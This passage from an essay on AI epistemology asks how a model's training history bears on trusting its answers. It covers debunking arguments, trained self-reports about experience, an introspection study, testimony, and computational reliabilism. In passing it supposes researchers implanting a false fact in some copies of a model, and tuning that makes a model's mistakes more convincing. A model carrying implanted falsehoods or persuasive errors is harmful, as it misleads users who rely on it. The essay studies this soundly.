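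Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that some of these worries disappear if more than one response to the same evidence can be rational. Cohen could then admit that he would have believed otherwise at Harvard without conceding that he is irrational. But learning about an influence can also be a sign that a belief is false, or that the believer has broken their own standards of reasoning. Vavova reports that Schoenfield herself thinks Cohen may have had reason to worry that he had broken his own standards.

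### Two models and a moral question

Suppose one developer's model consistently answers that eating meat is wrong, and another's consistently answers that it is not. Both learned from much the same text, and each can set out the arguments on both sides. They differ because the two companies gave their raters different instructions. A user who knows this is in much the same position as Cohen. If the user has no independent reason to think either company's instructions were more likely to lead to the truth about ethics, neither model's answer deserves more confidence than the other's. Assuming there is a right answer, exactly one of the models is right, so each has a 50% chance.

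More detail about the training could break the tie. One company might have told its raters to mark down any answer that could upset customers, while the other told its raters to check whether the arguments were sound. This difference would favour the second model without assuming anything about meat. Favouring the second company's methods because they produced the correct verdict about meat would be circular, since that verdict is in doubt.

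A user should also worry about some kinds of agreement. If every developer bought its ratings from the same firm, and that firm told its raters to reward the answer that eating meat is acceptable, all the models would agree. Their agreement would be evidence of the firm's instructions and almost no evidence about ethics. This supports Vavova's view over White's, because the reason for doubt is that a single unreliable influence shaped all the answers, which a user can recognize without any actual disagreement.

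The argument from origins proves too much if it counts against everything a model learned in training. A model would have answered "Sydney" if its training text had named Sydney as Australia's capital. But most writers name Canberra because it is the capital, so the text's influence does bear on the truth of the answer. The mere possibility that someone has implanted a false capital also gives a user little reason to doubt the answer. The user would have much more reason if researchers announced that they had implanted a false capital in half the copies of the model and would not say which half. That user would be in the position of the participant in the pet therapy experiment.

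It is even harder for a model to apply the argument to itself, because nearly everything it believes comes from training. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set that belief aside, he would have no way to judge whether he was likely to be mistaken, so her principle does not require him to revise it. Similarly, a model that set aside everything it got from training would have no way to evaluate its training. The remark "you only think that because of your training" is therefore not a defeater on its own. It becomes one if the speaker names a particular part of the training and there is good reason to think that part leads to mistakes.

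Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, uses the term "gray cases" for those in which learning where a belief came from causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. The discovery can still give the believer a practical reason to act. For example, a user who learns that all of a model's raters lived in one country might keep trusting its account of inheritance law in general, but check the answer before signing a will.

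### What a model says about its own experience

Nobody can look up whether a language model has experiences, and a developer can train a model to answer the question in a particular way. Suppose that a developer trains a model to answer "no" every time. Bayes's theorem shows how much a user can learn from that answer:

odds after the answer = odds before it × P(answer if the model has experiences) / P(answer if it has none).

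The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If training makes the model answer "no" whatever the facts are, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1. A user who thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the model had experiences should still think so after hearing the answer. The same is true if the developer trained the model to answer "yes", however moving its descriptions are.

If training only partly determines how a model answers when asked whether it has experiences, the answer can still be some evidence. Suppose a model with experiences would answer "yes" 30% of the time, and one without them 20% of the time. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability that the model has experiences from 10% to about 14%. A "no" has a ratio of 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, and lowers it from 10% to about 9%. These figures are invented, and in practice nobody knows the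 real ones.

This removes one possible reason for the user to think that a trained "no" is true. It doesn't affect other evidence, such as evidence about how the network works, and it gives the user no reason to think that the "no" is false. In the pet therapy experiment, by contrast, the participant learns that there is a good chance that something has distorted her judgement.

The condition "whatever the facts are" is also hard to meet. A developer might choose "no" only after a careful investigation, and be ready to choose "yes" if the investigation came out the other way. The model's answer would then be some evidence, just as a printed label is evidence of what the manufacturer found. But someone who had read the investigation would learn nothing more from the model's answer.

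Pre-training unintentionally causes a similar problem, because a model can learn to describe feelings by imitating human writers. Its reports are useful only if they vary with what is going on inside the model. Researchers can test this for some internal states by controlling those states themselves.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found the pattern of activations that went with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before its own text could have revealed the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. The most successful models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did this about 20% of the time at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, they never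 reported an injected thought.

A model that always gave the same answer could not have produced this result, because the injection was present in some trials and absent in others. No false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a report of an injected thought has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.20/0.03, or nearly 7. If half of all trials included an injection, such a report would raise the probability of one from 50% to at least 87%. A denial would lower it only to about 44 or 45%, because the model would fail to report about 80% of injections and would rarely report one that wasn't there. The 20% figure may also be somewhat high, since it comes from the setting that worked best.

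Unlike a trained "no", these reports are evidence about a model's activations. But researchers can't switch experience on and off as they can an injected concept. They therefore can't measure how often a model would report experiences it doesn't have, which they would need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio for reports of experience.

### Readings and testimony

Most users care more about whether they should believe an answer than about whether the model is justified in believing it. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, considers whether to classify the beliefs people get from chatbots with those they get from reading a thermometer or with those they get from a friend's testimony.

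According to Sosa's theory of instruments, which Iizuka takes up, a belief based on a thermometer reading is justified only if the thermometer is reliable in that situation. The person must also have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, such as its past success or the word of someone who knows. A model's training history could supply part of the basis for assuming the model is reliable.

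Philosophers commonly hold that testimony needs a speaker with certain characteristics, such as beliefs, intentions or responsibility for what they say. Elizabeth Fricker and Jennifer Lackey conclude on such grounds that machines cannot testify. Billy Wheeler instead holds that a speaker must be able to deceive or withhold information as the situation demands, and thinks some machines can. Iizuka doubts that widely available chatbots can.

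Whether the model's own warrant matters to the user depends on how testimony works. If speakers can only pass on justification they already have, a user cannot get it from a model whose beliefs lack warrant, so the dispute about functions and training matters to the user too. Lackey, however, requires a speaker's testimony to be reliable but does not require the speaker to know what they say. If something similar holds for machines, a user could learn from a reliable model even if training gave it no functions. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take this second approach in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They note that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs as people do, but they hold that a system can produce justified outputs if it reliably tracks the truth.

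Burge offered a more general reason to rely on machines in a 1998 paper, *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*. He thinks people are entitled to accept a message that they understand and that is presented as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He reasons that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, or from something that ultimately depends on one, and that rational sources tend towards truth. A person can therefore be entitled to rely on a computer without first establishing that it is reliable.

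This argument was more persuasive for the computers of 1998 than it is for language models. When a program printed an intelligible proof, its designers had usually made it follow valid rules, so the same design explained why the output made sense and why it was true. Pre-training rewards likely text, so a model can write an intelligible sentence about an obscure person's birthday and get the date right only by chance. A user may still start with Burge's entitlement, but knowing how models learn gives the user a reason to withhold trust on such subjects.

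Iizuka suggests asking how people treat a model's output instead of what kind of thing the model is. A person treats the model as a testifier if they see "Canberra" on the screen and simply believe it. They treat it as an instrument if they reason that models rarely get capitals wrong, so this answer is probably right. People also treat each other as instruments, for instance when they discount a friend's estimate of how soon he will arrive. Training history is most useful to someone who treats the model as an instrument, because it helps them interpret each answer.

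### Computational reliabilism

Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) gives the most developed account of when people may rely on opaque systems. It extends computational reliabilism, which he had earlier proposed for simulations, to machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. A system is reliable if it tends to give true or scientifically sound outputs in an appropriate range of cases, and a good record so far is not enough. The person does not have to see how the system calculated the output. Justification depends instead on reliability indicators, which Durán divides into three types.

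| Type of indicator | Examples |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | Testing outputs against independent data, sound methods of collecting and preparing data, a history of successful and failed uses |
| Scientific practice | Use of established theories and concepts, expertise of the people who build and run the system |
| Social assessment | Attempts to replicate results, debate among researchers, agreement with accepted knowledge |

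Many of these indicators are facts about how people developed the system. A technical score alone is not enough, as Durán argues using the case of Wu and Zhang. These two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals. Durán treats the network's score of 0.954 on a standard measure as an accuracy of about 95%, although the measure is strictly the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so its earlier score apparently reflected some real difference between the two groups of photographs.

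Durán nevertheless denies that this network's output could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Developers can raise a score through their choice of data and settings, and Wu and Zhang's categories had no connection to research on crime, psychology or law.

A simple reliabilist will object that if the network really classified new faces correctly 95% of the time, its outputs would justify belief, however strange its method. Durán leaves open how an indicator makes a system reliable. His verdict is easiest to defend if the indicators are evidence of how the network would do elsewhere. A high score on one collection of photographs is weak evidence of how it would do on other people's faces when nobody can explain why a face should reveal a conviction, and the network may have learned something about the photographs instead.

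The third type of indicator can reveal limits that tests miss. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for new uses of drugs, identified an arthritis drug called baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers pointed out that the drug could harm some patients, especially those with weak immune systems, and the team that had used the system largely accepted this. In another of Durán's examples, a network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. That was accurate for the patients in its data, but those with asthma could have received different care because of it. A doctor who assumed that everyone had received the same care would badly misread the prediction, so interpreting it correctly requires knowing about the training data.

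Durán accepts that his indicators come in degrees, may conflict and may change over time. He also accepts that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another. For example, IBM's Watson for Oncology was successful in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' best diagnoses in South Korea and Denmark. These concessions leave his theory without a rule for weighing one indicator against another, and so without a definite verdict in many cases.

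### The person using the system

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism focuses on the wrong process, because the belief belongs to a person and the process that forms it includes what that person does with the output. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may be certain that there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can then be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable process for the other.

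Iizuka has a simple formula for this combined process. Let a be the proportion of the model's answers that are true, and b the probability that the user correctly judges an answer, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The proportion of the user's resulting beliefs that are true is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

If the model is right 60% of the time and the user judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers the user accepts are true. Iizuka doesn't claim that people are this good at spotting a model's mistakes, since a model may not show the same signs of error as a person.

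The formula also shows why a user should care what the developers rewarded. Suppose that preference tuning leaves the model's accuracy at 60% but makes its mistakes more convincing, so that the user now judges correctly only 60% of the time. The proportion of true beliefs falls from 93% to about 69%, but a test of the model alone would not detect the change.

Schmidt and Blatt's other main amendment is to require a higher threshold for reliability when the moral stakes are higher. They compare this to the case of someone who remembers that their bank opens on Saturdays and decides to deposit a cheque then. If a mistake would mean a small fine, it seems natural to say they know the bank will be open, but if it would be disastrous, they don't seem to know until they have checked. Philosophers dispute whether stakes affect knowledge. Someone who thinks they don't can say that the person knows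 in both cases but would be reckless to act without checking in the second.

Requiring greater reliability will not solve every moral problem. Suppose a system predicts with 95% accuracy which defendants will fail to return for trial, and a judge jails everyone it identifies. The judge may well be justified in believing each prediction. But defendants also have a claim to hear the reasons for a decision and to contest it, and the system's accuracy doesn't let them do either. Raising it to 99% would mean fewer mistakes, but people wrongly identified still couldn't challenge the result. Where a decision needs a moral justification, a person must also review the system's output, hear objections and answer for what happens. A reliabilist can accept this, since it concerns what people may do with a belief and not whether the belief is justified.

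### What to ask about a model's training

To judge how far to trust a model's answers, a user should look for facts that change how likely those answers are to be right or how much they reveal.

| Question about training | What the answer could change |
|---|---|
| When did the training data end? | Whether to trust the model on subjects that change, such as who leads a country |
| What kinds of source did the data include on this subject? | How likely the model is to have learned the truth, and which people or places its answers fit |
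| What did later training reward on questions like this one? | Whether to expect the most accurate answer or the most agreeable one |
| Did the developer decide the answer in advance? | Whether the answer is evidence at all, beyond what it reveals about the developer's reasons |
| Did the test questions appear in training? | Whether the model's test scores show how it will do on new questions |
| Does the model share data, raters or a teacher with other models? | How much their agreement adds |

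The last of these can make a large difference. Suppose two models each answer about 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). If one is a student that perfectly copies the other, the figure stays at 80%.

Few users can find out all this for themselves. Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent certifiers do it for them, using what they call a construction model. This lists a system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers foresee, and what they have done about them. The certifiers would also have to consider whether the intended users understand the system's limits. Marchal and colleagues similarly want trust to depend on properties that others can verify, including competence and falsifiability, and they want technical records of where information came from.

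How much these facts matter depends on what else the user knows. If a model has correctly answered 990 of 1,000 new questions about capitals, learning that its developers used poor sources should hardly affect anyone's confidence in its answer that Australia's capital is Canberra, because the test measured its accuracy directly. Nobody has a list of correct answers for testing a model on whether eating meat is moral or whether a machine has experiences, so on those questions its training history may be some of the best evidence about whether its answers deserve any weight.
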